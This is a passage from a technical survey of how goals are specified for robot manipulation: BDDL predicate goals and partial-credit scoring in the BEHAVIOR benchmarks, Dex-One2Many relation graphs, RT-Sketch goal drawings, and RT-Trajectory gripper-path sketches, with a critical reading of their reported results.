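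*VerifLM* (2026) describes a system that takes an instruction in words, such as to hang a mug on a rack, and edits a picture of the scene to show the result. It derives a physically valid target pose for the mug from the edited picture, then looks for a workable grasp and a collision-free path. It can use existing 3D models or reconstruct the objects' shapes from a depth image. The user no longer has to stage the scene, but the system has to decide exactly where the mug should go, which the instruction doesn't specify.

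The system also assumes that the rack stays still while the robot works. The pose it computes is a position and orientation in the room, so if someone moves the rack, the robot will take the mug to where the rack used to be.

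## Relations between objects as goals

A predicate goal such as "the mug hangs on the rack" contains no coordinates, so it stays the same when someone moves the rack. Most work on such goals for household robots takes place in simulation, where a program can check every relation.

### BEHAVIOR and its goal language

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 100 simulated household activities, such as packing lunches and cleaning a bathtub. It defines each activity in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL) with an initial condition, from which the simulator generates starting scenes, and a goal condition.

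Both are built from predicates. A predicate takes one or two objects and returns true or false, as in cooked(apple) or ontop(mug, tray). BDDL combines predicates with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". It also has quantifiers, which apply a condition to a whole category of objects:

- forall requires the condition for every object in the category, so "every toy is inside the box" works with one toy or a hundred.
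- exists requires it for at least one object.
- for_n requires it for at least n objects.
- for_pairs matches objects of two categories one to one, for example a hamburger to each basket, until one category runs out. A variant, for_n_pairs, requires at least n such pairs.

In one activity, the robot has to serve snacks on two trays. The goal requires all the sausages and no cherries on one tray, and all the cherries on the other. Either tray can hold the sausages, whereas a goal image would have to show them on a particular tray.

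To check a goal, the simulator breaks the formula into single predicates applied to particular objects, tests each one against the simulated scene, then combines the answers. For cooked(apple), it looks up the apple's temperature record, while for spatial relations it uses geometry. The simulator described in *iGibson 2.0* (2021) can also generate scenes that satisfy given predicates. To place one object inside another, it proposes poses, then uses a bounding box and rays cast from the object to test whether each pose fits.

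Predicates can describe conditions that are unrelated to pose and hard to see in a picture, such as whether food is cooked through.

Srivastava and colleagues hired freelancers without a background in logic to write the definitions. The freelancers assembled formulas from visual blocks and could press a button to check whether the goal was feasible in three simulated homes. Each definition cost $15, and each activity has two because people differ on what counts as doing it.

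### Counting the scenes that satisfy a goal

For the mug example, the goal is

ontop(mug, tray)

Suppose the tray measures 40 by 30 cm and the mug's base is 8 cm wide. If the whole base must be on the tray, the centre of the mug can be in any of 32 × 22 = 704 one-centimetre squares. Counting the handle's direction in steps of 10° gives 704 × 36 = 25,344 ways to place the mug upright. If the blank sheet of paper can lie in 5,000 places and 18 distinguishable directions, there are about 2.3 billion combinations, ignoring overlaps. The user would accept any of them as the final scene, but a goal image specifies only one at the same resolution.

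But the formula doesn't mention the glass either. If the glass can stand in 5,000 places, the formula accepts about 11 trillion scenes, and only one in 5,000 of them has the glass in its original place. The formula also leaves out the mug's orientation, so a mug lying on its side could count as being on the tray.

The formula suits the handleless cup from the discussion of poses, because every rotation around the cup's vertical axis satisfies it. It is less useful when the exact placement matters. A user who wants the mug 2 cm from the tray's left edge, with its handle towards the window, would need a target pose or predicates for those conditions.

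### Partial credit

A complete goal can be hard to reach, so Srivastava and colleagues also score partial progress. They "flatten" the goal into a list of options, each of which is a set of literals that would satisfy it. A literal is a predicate applied to particular objects, or the negation of one. If C_i is the set of literals in option i, the score is

Q = max_i (number of true literals in C_i / number of literals in C_i)

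In the example definition for packing a lunch, a hamburger, an apple and some water must be inside a basket, and the basket must be on the countertop. The basket starts on the countertop, so Q is 0.25 before the robot moves.

In 2021, Srivastava and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents on the 12 simplest activities. With realistic movement and sensing, every agent had a Q of 0. Most still failed when they started one second before the end of a successful human demonstration.

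*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the benchmark to 1,000 activities, chosen largely from a survey asking 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks entries by their average Q on 100 of these tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry. On the public test scenes, it had a Q of 0.446 and fully completed 27.3% of attempts. Since a full success counts as 1, unfinished attempts contributed about 0.17 of the 0.446. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), on the winner of the previous year's challenge, attributes roughly half of that entry's score to partial successes.

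The same Q can correspond to very different outcomes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another system, tested on the public scenes, had a Q of 0.700 both for cooking a frozen pie and for tidying a bathroom. The system finished the pie in seven of ten attempts but the bathroom in two.

These formulas are used to score the robot, but the robot doesn't necessarily receive them as input. The policy trained by Larchenko and colleagues gets a learned code for each of the 100 tasks, with no formula or text. Adding a condition about the glass would change the score without changing what the policy does. For 14 tasks, the team used an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra that controlled the robot through software tools. The agent's average Q on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Such an agent could at least take a new condition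 as input without further training.

### From images to relations

A simulator has the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to infer the relations between objects from sensor data. One approach is to give a camera image to a classifier or a vision-language model, which predicts whether, for example, a mug is on a tray. Another is to estimate the objects' poses and apply a geometric test.

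Either way, the judge's errors become part of the goal. If h(o) is 1 when the judge accepts image o and 0 otherwise, the robot is really working towards

A(h) = {τ : h(cam(s_T)) = 1}

A false "yes" lets the robot stop with the mug still in the gripper above the tray, while a false "no" makes it keep moving a mug that is already in place. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of literals in the goal. The flattened goals in the original BEHAVIOR benchmark contain between 1 and 25 literals. If a judge is right about each literal 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every literal right 60% of the time for a goal with 10 literals and 28% for a goal with 25.

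Someone also has to choose the vocabulary for describing goals. In BEHAVIOR-1K, annotators and a language model decided which properties apply to which objects, so an apple can be cooked or sliced but not switched on. Users can't specify a goal that depends on a property outside this vocabulary.

*ExoPredicator* (2025) extends the vocabulary by having a vision-language model look at a recorded run and propose new predicates that could help with planning. The system then selects a subset, favouring predicates that reduce the computation a planner needs to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. The model is prompted not to propose predicates based purely on pose, so the new vocabulary would not bring back exact placement. The paper simplifies perception to concentrate on planning, so it does not establish how reliably a robot could recognise the new predicates in camera images.

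### Dex-One2Many

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dex-One2Many*, use a fixed vocabulary but let a vision-language model choose the relations. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches one short video of a person doing a task. It names the objects and lists the relations that become true, in order. The prompt tells it to choose from the list and never invent a predicate. The main relations have these tests:

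- on_top: the object's lowest point is within a set distance of the supporting surface.
- inside: a reference point on the object is within a set distance of the container's interior.
- contact: the working part of a tool is within a set distance of the target's centre.
- seat: a part such as a peg has moved to within a set distance of its final position in the other object.
- grasp: the hand holds the object in one of a set of grasps already tested in simulation.

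For a video of someone sweeping a toy cat into a dustpan, the model returned grasp(hand, brush), contact(brush, toy) and inside(toy, dustpan). The system adds approach stages, such as one where the toy is near the dustpan but not yet inside it. Each stage becomes a graph whose nodes are the hand, the objects and their functional parts, and whose edges are the relations. Each graph describes a set of acceptable states, because it contains no coordinates or paths from the video. One query took 12 to 21 seconds and cost less than five cents.

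Lee and colleagues use the graphs to train a policy in simulation. For each stage, they generate 10,000 starting states that satisfy its relations, with varied object positions and grasps, so the policy can practise the end of the task before it has learned the beginning. They also reward the policy for getting closer to satisfying each relation.

Dex-One2Many was tested on five tasks, using a real arm with a many-jointed hand, against two methods that follow the video more closely. One copies the person's hand movements, and the other rewards the robot for reproducing the object's movement. When the objects' starting and goal positions matched the video, Dex-One2Many was 6.5 percentage points ahead. In new layouts, with 20 trials per task, its success rate averaged 75%, 71 percentage points above the next-best method. Its rates on individual tasks ranged from 60% to 85%, while the other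 methods never exceeded 15%.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn from relations without copying a particular motion. But the size of the gap reflects the training method as well as the goal format. In a simulated version of the sweeping task, success fell from over 90% to about 16% when training no longer included starts from the middle of the task. Without the rewards derived from relations, success stayed at 0%.

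The stages also partly specify how to do the task, since the policy is rewarded for touching the toy with the brush. But the success test in training checks only a relation from the final goal, inside(toy, dustpan), so putting the toy in the dustpan by hand would also pass.

If a person filmed themselves carrying the mug around the glass, the graphs would contain grasp(hand, mug) and on_top(mug, tray). The vocabulary has no relation for avoiding an object, so the graphs would omit the detour along with the irrelevant details of the motion.

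### Keeping everything else as it was

A user can protect the glass by naming it, for example by adding ontop(glass, table). To protect objects that the user didn't think of, a system could require every other relation to end as it began. This is the "left as it was" reading of a mask, written in logic. Let P be the set of all predicates applied to objects other than the mug. The goal becomes

ontop(mug, tray) ∧ ⋀_{p ∈ P} (p(s_T) ⇔ p(s_0))

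where ∧ means "and", and the large ⋀ joins one condition for each p in P. Each condition requires p to have the same truth value at the end as at the start.

This short formula expands into 1,900 conditions when there are 19 other objects, ten predicates for single objects and five for ordered pairs (10 × 19 + 5 × 19 × 18). A judge that is right about each condition 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only about 15% of the time. Partial credit also becomes nearly meaningless, because a robot that does nothing satisfies 1,900 of the 1,901 conditions, failing only the requested change.

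The added conditions are too strict about the paper. If the gripper brushes it onto the floor, ontop(paper, table) becomes false and the run fails, although the user doesn't mind where the paper ends up. The user can exempt the paper, but then has to think of every such exception. The conditions are also too loose about the glass, which can slide 20 cm and still be on the table. Like a goal image, the conditions apply only to the end of the run.

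Srivastava and colleagues measure disturbance separately instead of adding it to the goal. One measure adds up how far the robot moves things, and another counts changes in the logical state of the scene. Both can compare the start with the end or accumulate changes along the way. The accumulated versions would register a glass that the robot pushed away and put back. Because people also disturb a room while doing chores, each measure can be expressed relative to a human demonstration of the same task.

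The measures don't affect Q, which determines the ranking in the 2026 challenge. A robot can therefore knock over any number of objects that the goal doesn't mention and still receive full marks.

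## Hand-drawn sketches of the finished scene

A goal sketch is a drawing of the scene as it should look when the robot has finished. It can show roughly where on the tray the mug should stand, which the predicate ontop(mug, tray) doesn't specify. Unlike a photograph, a sketch doesn't specify the lighting or the grain of the table, and the user can draw it without first putting the mug on the tray.

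*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that takes goal sketches as input. One example is setting a dinner table, where a drawing shows the whole arrangement at once. An instruction to put the plate, napkin and utensils on the table doesn't specify how to arrange them, and a precise instruction would have to give a distance for every fork.

Many drawings can depict the same scene, and one drawing can depict many scenes. If D(o) is the set of drawings that a person might make of the camera image o, the acceptance set of a goal sketch g is

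A(g) = {τ : g ∈ D(cam(s_T))}

where ∈ means "is a member of". Sundaresan and colleagues narrow down D with some assumptions. A sketch must have black outlines and may have colour. It must show the edges of the table, the drawer handles and the objects that matter to the task, but its lines don't have to match the photograph pixel by pixel. It may omit irrelevant details, but it must not add anything absent from the scene, such as text or scribbles. The user therefore can't cross out the space above the glass or write "keep away" next to it.

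### From 500 drawings to 80,000

To train a policy by imitation, the team needed a goal sketch for every recorded run. They had about 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, which other researchers had collected for RT-1, an earlier policy that follows written instructions. Sketching that many goals by hand was impractical, so they trained a network to turn photographs into drawings.

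They started from a network that other researchers had trained on 1,000 internet photographs, each with outline drawings by five people. They then took the final images of 500 robot runs and traced the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects in black, leaving out the robot's arm. After further training on these traces, the network could draw the last frame of every run, which allowed hindsight labelling with drawings instead of photographs.

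The network learns from two signals. A second network learns to distinguish its drawings from human ones, and the first network learns to make that difficult. There is also a penalty for departing from the human drawings of the same photograph:

min_k ‖T(o) − g_k‖₁

Here T(o) is the network's drawing of photograph o, and g_1, g_2, … are the human drawings of it. The minimum means only the closest human drawing counts. If one person draws the folds in a jacket and another leaves them out, the network can match either. Averaging the penalty over all the drawings would favour a compromise that nobody drew. But each robot photograph has only one human drawing, so any variation between people's drawings of the same photograph comes from the internet photographs.

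During training, each run's goal takes one of four forms at random:

- a line drawing made by the network
- the same drawing with colour from a blurred copy of the photograph
- an edge-detected image, in which a standard filter marks every sharp change in brightness
- the original photograph

The policy stacks this goal with the six most recent camera images and feeds them into the image-processing part of RT-1. It omits the part of RT-1 that reads instructions but otherwise keeps the same architecture. The policy outputs movements of the arm and the wheeled base, and it can also end the run.

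RT-Goal-Image, a goal-image policy trained for comparison, has the same architecture as the sketch policy but was trained with only photographs as goals. The two policies therefore differ in both the variety of their training goals and the kind of goal they receive at test time.

Sundaresan and colleagues could have turned the user's drawing into a photorealistic image and given that to an existing goal-image policy. They decided against this because image generators can invent details and may not match the look of the robot's camera images. They also note that Cui and colleagues (2022) had earlier found scene photographs better than sketches, but had not trained a policy on sketches.

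### Tests on six skills

The tests used a real mobile robot with one arm and an overhead camera. For each of six skills, the team prepared 15 scenarios, each with photographs of the starting and finished scenes, a written instruction and goal sketches. Before each run, an operator arranged the objects to match the starting photograph. RT-1 then received the written instruction, RT-Goal-Image received the photograph of the finished scene, and RT-Sketch received a goal sketch.

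One measure is the distance in pixels between the centre of the moved object and its centre in the goal photograph. People marked both centres by hand so that object detector errors would not affect the result. For the other measure, 62 people watched recordings without knowing which policy they showed. They rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) the statements that the robot did what the instruction meant and that it reproduced the arrangement in the goal picture.

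The team also counted runs with excessive retrying, in which the policy keeps picking objects up and putting them down again to match the goal more closely. This can knock objects off the table or undo the robot's earlier progress. The table gives the average error in pixels and then the share of runs with excessive retrying.

| Test | RT-1 (language) | RT-Sketch | RT-Goal-Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
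| Move one object near another | 5.43, 0% | 3.49, 6% | 3.89, 33% |
| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.69, 0% | 4.77, 13% | 4.74, 20% |
| Open a drawer | 4.51, 0% | 3.34, 0% | 4.98, 7% |
| Close a drawer | 2.69, 0% | 3.02, 0% | 3.71, 7% |
| Knock an object over | 7.39, 0% | 5.36, 13% | 5.63, 40% |
| Stand an object upright | 7.84, 6% | 5.08, 0% | 4.18, 27% |
| Move near, with distractors | not tested | 4.78, 13% | 7.95, 67% |
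| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03, 40% | 4.45, 13% | not tested |

On the six ordinary skills, sketches and photographs led to similar precision. In five of the six, the difference between them was smaller than the spread reported for either. They differed more clearly in retrying, which averaged about 5% for RT-Sketch and 22% for RT-Goal-Image. Sundaresan and colleagues think the goal-image policy is too sensitive to small pixel differences. A line drawing has no texture or shading for a policy to match, so it may be an easier goal to meet.

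The pixel error doesn't capture the damage that retrying can do. According to the project website for *RT-Sketch*, a person watched each recording and paused it when the robot had achieved alignment, and the error was computed from that frame, or from the last frame if the robot never achieved it. If the robot put the mug exactly in place on the tray, then kept adjusting it and knocked over the glass, the run could still have an error of zero. Raters could also agree with the rating statements after such a run, because the statements concern whether the robot achieved alignment at some point "during the rollout".

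The distractor test repeated the 15 "move near" scenarios with five to nine extra objects on the table. The error rose from 3.49 to 4.78 for RT-Sketch and from 3.89 to 7.95 for RT-Goal-Image. RT-Goal-Image often picked up and put down the wrong object, and in one run it took a blue can instead of a blue bag of chips. It retried excessively in 10 of the 15 runs, compared with 2 for RT-Sketch. RT-Sketch's average ratings were about 1.5 times as high as RT-Goal-Image's for following the instruction and 1.6 times as high for the arrangement.

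The version of *RT-Sketch* (2024) submitted to the Conference on Robot Learning adds significance tests, with p-values of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻¹² for the distractor test. These tests treat each person's rating as a separate observation, although several people rated the same run. They show that raters saw a difference in these 30 runs, but they are weaker evidence about how the policies would do in new scenes.

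Some of the ambiguous instructions could refer to several objects, such as "move apple near orange" with more than one orange on the table. Others used directions, such as "move left apple near orange", or were more abstract, such as "complete the rainbow". Average ratings were more than twice as high with sketches as with language, but because the rating scale starts at 1, this ratio has no exact meaning.

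RT-1 had not learned directions such as "left" in training, so its limited vocabulary explains part of its poor result. A policy that understood "left" might not need a drawing for the second kind of instruction. Better understanding of language would not help with the first kind, because the sentence doesn't identify the orange.

### Level of detail and who draws

Sundaresan and colleagues also varied how detailed the goal sketches were. For a free-hand sketch, a person drew on a blank canvas with the photograph next to it. For a line sketch, they traced the outlines over the photograph. The table gives the average error in pixels.

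| Type of sketch | Move near | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-hand | 7.21 | 3.75 |
| Traced lines | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Traced lines with colour | 3.45 | 2.48 |
| Edge-detected photograph | 3.36 | 2.13 |

Each figure is supposed to come from five trials, but the figures for traced lines are identical to those from the 15-scenario tests, so the rows may not cover the same runs.

Whether a sketch was traced or free-hand mattered more than its colour or fine detail. For moving an object, the error with free-hand sketches was more than twice the error with traced ones. Raters gave runs with free-hand sketches about 4 out of 7 on average, and runs with traced sketches nearly 7. Sundaresan and colleagues describe free-hand sketches as not far behind traced ones, which is fair for the drawer task, though errors in perspective and scale sometimes led the policy to the wrong drawer.

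The team asked six people whose sketches were not in the training data to trace five goal photographs each. Ratings of the resulting 30 runs by 22 raters were not significantly lower than those for the original sketches, and did not differ significantly between the people who drew them. This suggests that the policy tolerates differences in line style. It is weaker evidence that the policy tolerates differences in what people choose to draw, because they all traced the same finished scenes.

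Someone had to arrange and photograph those scenes before anyone could trace them, which is the work a sketch is supposed to save. Sundaresan and colleagues point out that a user could draw over the current camera image instead. The user could then trace the table, the tray and the glass, which are already in the right place. But the mug is still on the left of the table, so the user would have to draw it on the tray by eye, at the right size and angle. The reported tests cover fully traced sketches and free-hand ones, but not this mixture, which is probably what a user at home would draw.

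### Cans that stayed on their sides

RT-Sketch essentially failed at standing cans and bottles upright. It tended to move a can to the right place but leave it on its side, while RT-1 stood the can up but often in the wrong place. Because the pixel error compares only the objects' centres, RT-Sketch has the lower error on this skill, 5.08 against 7.84, even though RT-1 did what the user wanted.

The conference submission suggests that an imperfect sketch may fail to convey the exact orientation. This can't be the whole explanation, because RT-Goal-Image made the same mistake with photographs that showed the can upright. Its ratings were slightly lower than RT-Sketch's.

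Another possible cause is the training data. RT-Sketch favours skills that are common in its training data, particularly movements in some direction, and occasionally performs the wrong skill. When a picture shows the can upright in a new place, the robot has to both move it and stand it up, and a policy with this bias could move the can and stop. The instruction "place the can upright" specifies the second action directly. The team also trained a policy that takes a sketch and an instruction together. In the demonstrations on their website, it stood the can up in the right place, but they give no success rate.

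Other failures involved the wrong object. In one run, the policy moved an orange next to a green can, where a different object should have gone. Sundaresan and colleagues suspect the cause was the network that made the training sketches, because it sometimes added shapes or left out details. A policy trained on such sketches may match an orange to a drawing of something else.

Loose outlines can also be useful. In one distractor scene, several pieces of fruit matched the drawing, and the user would have accepted any of them. A photograph would have specified one particular fruit. Whether this freedom helps depends on the user, who might be happy with any apple but want their own mug. Colour in the sketch could help tell two mugs apart.

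### Whether omission means irrelevance

In the published abstract, Sundaresan and colleagues (2025) claim that because sketches are minimal, they can help to separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones. In the conference submission, they propose more explicitly that the details a user includes or leaves out indicate to the policy what matters. On this view, if the user leaves the sheet of paper out of the drawing, the robot will treat the paper's position as unimportant.

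RT-Sketch mostly ignored the extra objects in the distractor test and completed the task, but this result can't show that omitting an object has a special meaning in drawings. The goal photographs presumably omitted the same objects, because they came from the same prepared scenarios and the operator added the distractors after matching the table to the starting photograph.

The difference might come from training instead. RT-Goal-Image learned from photographs of the same table as in the camera images, usually with the same objects on it. RT-Sketch learned from four kinds of goals, some with missing lines, which may have made it less dependent on a complete match. The team could have tested this by giving RT-Sketch photographic goals in the distractor scenes, since photographs were one of the four kinds. If it had still ignored the extra objects, the varied training would be a better explanation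 than the use of sketches as goals. The conference submission's list of runs doesn't include this test.

The rule that omitted objects are irrelevant is also unlikely to come from the training sketches. The network that draws them receives only the last frame of a run. Suppose the robot moves an apple in one run and a can in another, and both runs end with the same picture of the two side by side. The network cannot tell these runs apart, so whether it leaves out the can does not depend on whether the can had to move.

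The network's omissions can only depend on how things look. The people who drew the internet photographs often left out background and fine detail. The robot traces always left out the arm, so the policy could learn that a missing arm is normal. The traces also left out objects that the person tracing considered irrelevant, but the network can only imitate that choice from the objects' appearance and position.

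The recordings themselves give the policy a different reason to leave omitted objects alone. In a simplified version of the training data, every run moves exactly one of five objects, and the network leaves out each object 10% of the time, whether or not it moved. The best policy for these data would behave as follows:

- If a drawn object is out of place, that is the one to move. The omitted objects should stay where they are, as should all the other drawn ones.
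- If all the drawn objects are already in place and one object is missing from the drawing, the missing one must be the one to move.

In the first case, the policy leaves omitted objects alone because people moved only one thing at a time. In the second, the policy interprets omission as an instruction to move the object, which is the opposite of what the user would mean.

The mug task is like the first case. If the user draws the mug on the tray and leaves out the glass, the policy will probably not pick up the glass, but this is more a learned habit than a safeguard. If the glass is in the way, the policy's behavior depends on how people handled obstacles in the recordings. It would treat an omitted sheet of paper the same way, so the user cannot indicate that one may move and the other may not.

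Blank space in a drawing, unlike the area outside a mask, can also be read literally. If a drawing shows a table without a glass, it could mean that the robot should take the glass away. Sundaresan and colleagues rule out this reading by letting users omit irrelevant details, but the robot then has to know which objects are irrelevant before it can interpret the drawing.

The tests don't measure whether omitted objects stayed in place. The pixel error covers only the object the robot was supposed to move, and the ratings concern the instruction and the overall arrangement. A direct test would use the same table with two drawings, one with the glass and one without, and measure how often the robot moves or tips the glass.

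If the sketch included the glass, the goal would show it in place, but the policy might still knock it over. In one run with distractor objects, RT-Sketch correctly moved a green can towards a red one, then knocked over the red can, even though that can was part of the goal. Like a goal image, a sketch also can't express the rule against carrying the mug over the glass.

Training could make it clearer what leaving an object out of a sketch means. If designers removed untouched objects from the training sketches, the policy could learn that omitted objects stay where they are. To teach it that the paper is allowed to move, they would also need recordings in which the robot pushes omitted objects aside.

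The team's later experiment on a second robot comes a little closer to this, because people drew the training goals by hand and could decide, with the task in mind, what to leave out. They sketched goals for 60 table-setting demonstrations in a total of less than 15 minutes, and the resulting policy succeeded in 10 of 15 trials. The website shows successful runs with napkins on the table and people moving about, but gives no separate success rate for them.

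### Later uses of drawings

More recent work supports the idea that a goal picture doesn't need photographic detail. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes a system that generates a goal image from an instruction and a picture of the current scene. It predicts where the relevant objects are and where they should end up, marks both areas with masks, and creates the image. The success of the policy using the image had a correlation of about 0.9 with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state, and about 0 with photorealism. But the generated images were edited pictures of the scene, so the result doesn't show that a policy would do as well with outlines.

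Sundaresan and colleagues suggested assembly diagrams as future work, and several groups have since worked on them. *Manual2Skill* (2025) gives the robot the pages of a furniture manual and 3D models of the parts. Each picture shows one step, and the system works out which parts to join and what pose each should have. *JARVIS* (2026) also concerns robotic assembly from visual manuals. A manual specifies the order of the intermediate stages, which a single goal sketch does not, but someone has to draw every stage.

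Other systems use drawings that do not show the finished scene. With *Interleave-VLA* (2025), a user can insert a sketch of an object into a written instruction to show which object they mean. The policy handled such sketches although it had not seen any in training. The user still has to describe in words where the object should go. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a model draws boxes and arrows on the camera image as a step between reasoning about a task and acting.

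Users of *AnyUser* (2026) draw on a photograph of the current scene. They can mark a route around furniture, or draw an arrow across a tabletop to show which area the robot should cover and in which direction. Sundaresan and colleagues tried something similar on their second robot, using an arrow drawn over the current image to show which drawer to open or close. Drawing an arrow took less than five seconds, and the user no longer had to imagine the finished scene.

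## Drawn paths for the robot's gripper

An arrow on a picture of the current scene specifies a movement instead of a finished scene. A trajectory sketch extends the arrow into a full path, with marks where the gripper should grasp and let go. In the mug example, the user could draw a curve from the mug, around the glass, to the tray. This specifies the route more directly than any format discussed so far.

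The 2023 policy RT-Trajectory, from Gu and colleagues, takes such a curve as its only description of the task.

### From a recorded run to a sketch

The policy needs a sketch for every run in its training data. The published paper, *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues), describes how a program makes them by hindsight labelling:

1. It reads the 3D position of the gripper's centre at each time step from the robot's own sensors.
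2. It projects each position into the camera image. This requires knowing the camera's position and optics, and it assumes that neither the camera nor the robot's base moves during the run.
3. It joins the resulting pixels with straight lines on a blank image.
4. It colours the curve. At step t of a run with T steps, the red channel is (t + 1)/T, so it gets brighter from start to finish. The green channel can encode height as (h − h_min)/(h_max − h_min), where h is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base.
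5. It draws a green circle where the gripper grasps an object and a blue one where it lets go.

The program finds the grasps by comparing the commanded position of the fingers with the measured one. If the fingers have closed less than commanded, an object is probably holding them apart.

The 2D version of the sketch has the curve, the time colouring and the circles, and the 2.5D version adds height. Gu and colleagues trained policies for both.

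Like RT-Sketch, the policy is a version of RT-1 without the part that reads instructions, and it stacks the sketch with each of the six latest camera images. The network's image encoder was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The weights for the sketch's channels start at zero, so the sketch has no effect until training changes them. Gu and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions. The sketch stays the same throughout a run, so the policy must infer from the camera images how much of the path is left.

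### Seven unfamiliar skills

Gu and colleagues (2024) report on their project website that the training data contain 73,334 runs from the RT-1 recordings. The runs cover eight skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, with 17 kitchen items. The main test used seven skills that were not in the training data, and people drew the sketches.

Gu and colleagues compared the results with those of RT-1 and RT-2, which take written instructions, and a third policy, which takes a goal image. Unlike RT-1, RT-2 had also learned from images and questions from the internet. The table gives the share of successful runs.

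| Skill | Scenes | 2.5D sketch | 2D sketch | Goal image | RT-1 | RT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place fruit in a container | 12 | 75% | 75% | 8% | 0% | 33% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 6 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 6 | 100% | 67% | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| Restock a drawer | 12 | 67% | 92% | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 8 | 38% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
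| Fold a towel | 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swivel an office chair | 10 | 70% | 0% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Overall | | 67% | 50% | 26% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The paper reports 64 trials per policy, but the listed scenes add up to 58. The sketch results fit 58 trials, with 39 successes in 2.5D and 29 in 2D. The overall figures for the other two policies fit 54 trials, with 9 successes for RT-1 and 6 for RT-2. Weighting the goal-image results by the listed scenes gives 23%, not the reported 26%. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, but the results for individual skills come from very few runs.

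Google DeepMind's announcement for a wider audience, *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), reports success rates of 63% for RT-Trajectory and 29% for RT-2 on 41 unfamiliar tasks. Those figures presumably come from a different set of tests.

Gu and colleagues think sketches help because a new task can involve a familiar movement. "Fold towel" was a new instruction for RT-1, but moving one corner of a towel to another resembles picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, and a sketch shows the policy that resemblance.

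To check how new the movements were, they compared each test run with the training runs using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk the whole of one path and a dog the whole of the other, without either turning back. Placing fruit in a tall bowl was close to some training runs in which the robot moved one object near another. For many of the new skills, though, even the nearest training paths were further away than is typical within the training data. The measure ignores the hand's orientation and when the gripper opens or closes, so two runs can be close and still require different actions.

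### Why picking from a chair needs height

All points along a camera's line of sight appear at the same pixel. If the camera looks down at 45°, a gripper 20 cm above the table appears at the same pixel as one at table level 20 cm further away. A curve that goes up in the picture could therefore mean either lifting the object or moving it further away. In one pair of runs with the same curve, the 2.5D policy lifted the object, while the 2D policy pushed it further away.

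Adding the height removes the ambiguity, because a sloping line of sight passes through each height only once. The pixel and the height together determine one point in space. (The green value only identifies a height if h_min and h_max are the same for every sketch.)

In training, the robot had not picked anything up at the height of a chair's seat. With a 2D curve, the policy had to infer that height from the camera images, where an error of a few centimetres can make the gripper miss the object. It failed in all eight scenes. When the sketch included height, the robot succeeded in three of the eight. Swivelling the chair also required contact at an unfamiliar height, and including height in the sketch raised the success rate from 0% to 70%.

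More recent work also finds that missing height matters. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, have a vision-language model draw a 2D path from an instruction and pass the path to a separate policy. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *3D HAMSTER*, tested these paths with a policy that works on point clouds. To place a flat path in a point cloud, a program gives each path point the depth of the surface visible at that pixel. A path that should run 20 cm above the table therefore ends up on the table, further from the camera. Hwang and colleagues call this the graffiti effect.

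In simulated scenes without added disturbances, the policy succeeded 53.8% of the time with no path, 49.5% with the flat path and 62.9% with a path that included depth. When they averaged over scenes with changed lighting, textures, objects and camera positions as well, the flat path was slightly better than none, 38.8% against 36.6%. In pouring tests on a real arm, where the height of the cup is critical, the average scores were 50% without a path, 45% with a flat one and 68% with depth. (The pouring scores give partial credit for reaching, grasping and transporting the cup.)

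### What the person drawing contributes

The people who drew the sketches for RT-Trajectory could see the scene and knew the task. Given an instruction such as "pick apple from chair", RT-1 had to find the apple, plan an approach and choose where to close its gripper. For the same task, the sketch supplied the apple's position, the approach and the place to grasp.

Part of the gain may therefore come from this extra information. If users find it easy to provide, this is an advantage of the format. But the test doesn't show that a curve is better than other ways of conveying the same information, such as a list of coordinates or a detailed instruction to a policy that can follow it. RT-1 and RT-2 are also early policies, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones follow instructions.

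Gu and colleagues also chose the test sketch for each scene by trying sketches on a separate 2.5D policy and keeping the first one that worked. If none worked within the allowed number of attempts, they kept the last. The 2.5D policies in the final test differed from this separate policy only in their random seeds.

Such a selection can have a large effect. For example, if each sketch has a 40% chance of working in a scene, independently of earlier attempts, a person with three attempts will find a working sketch in 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of scenes. The reported 67% is the success rate with pretested sketches, and the paper gives no rate for first attempts. It also doesn't describe a similar search for the best wording of the instructions. Because the sketches were pretested with a 2.5D policy, the selection may also have favoured the 2.5D version over the 2D one.

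The goal images came from these same trial runs, so in scenes where every attempt had failed, the goal image showed the end of a failed run, perhaps with the apple still on the chair. A sketch from a failed run can still be good, and the tested policies sometimes succeeded with such sketches. The paper doesn't give the number of scenes where every attempt failed, so it is hard to know how much they hurt the goal-image policy.

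HAMSTER provides a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the user only writes an instruction and the model draws the path. Li and colleagues tested the same kind of low-level policy in simulation with and without these paths, and the average success rate rose from 35% to 46% with them. A person's knowledge of the solution can't explain the increase, but the model's additional training might explain it, especially as that training included paths from the simulator on which the test scenes were based.

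### Redrawing after a failure

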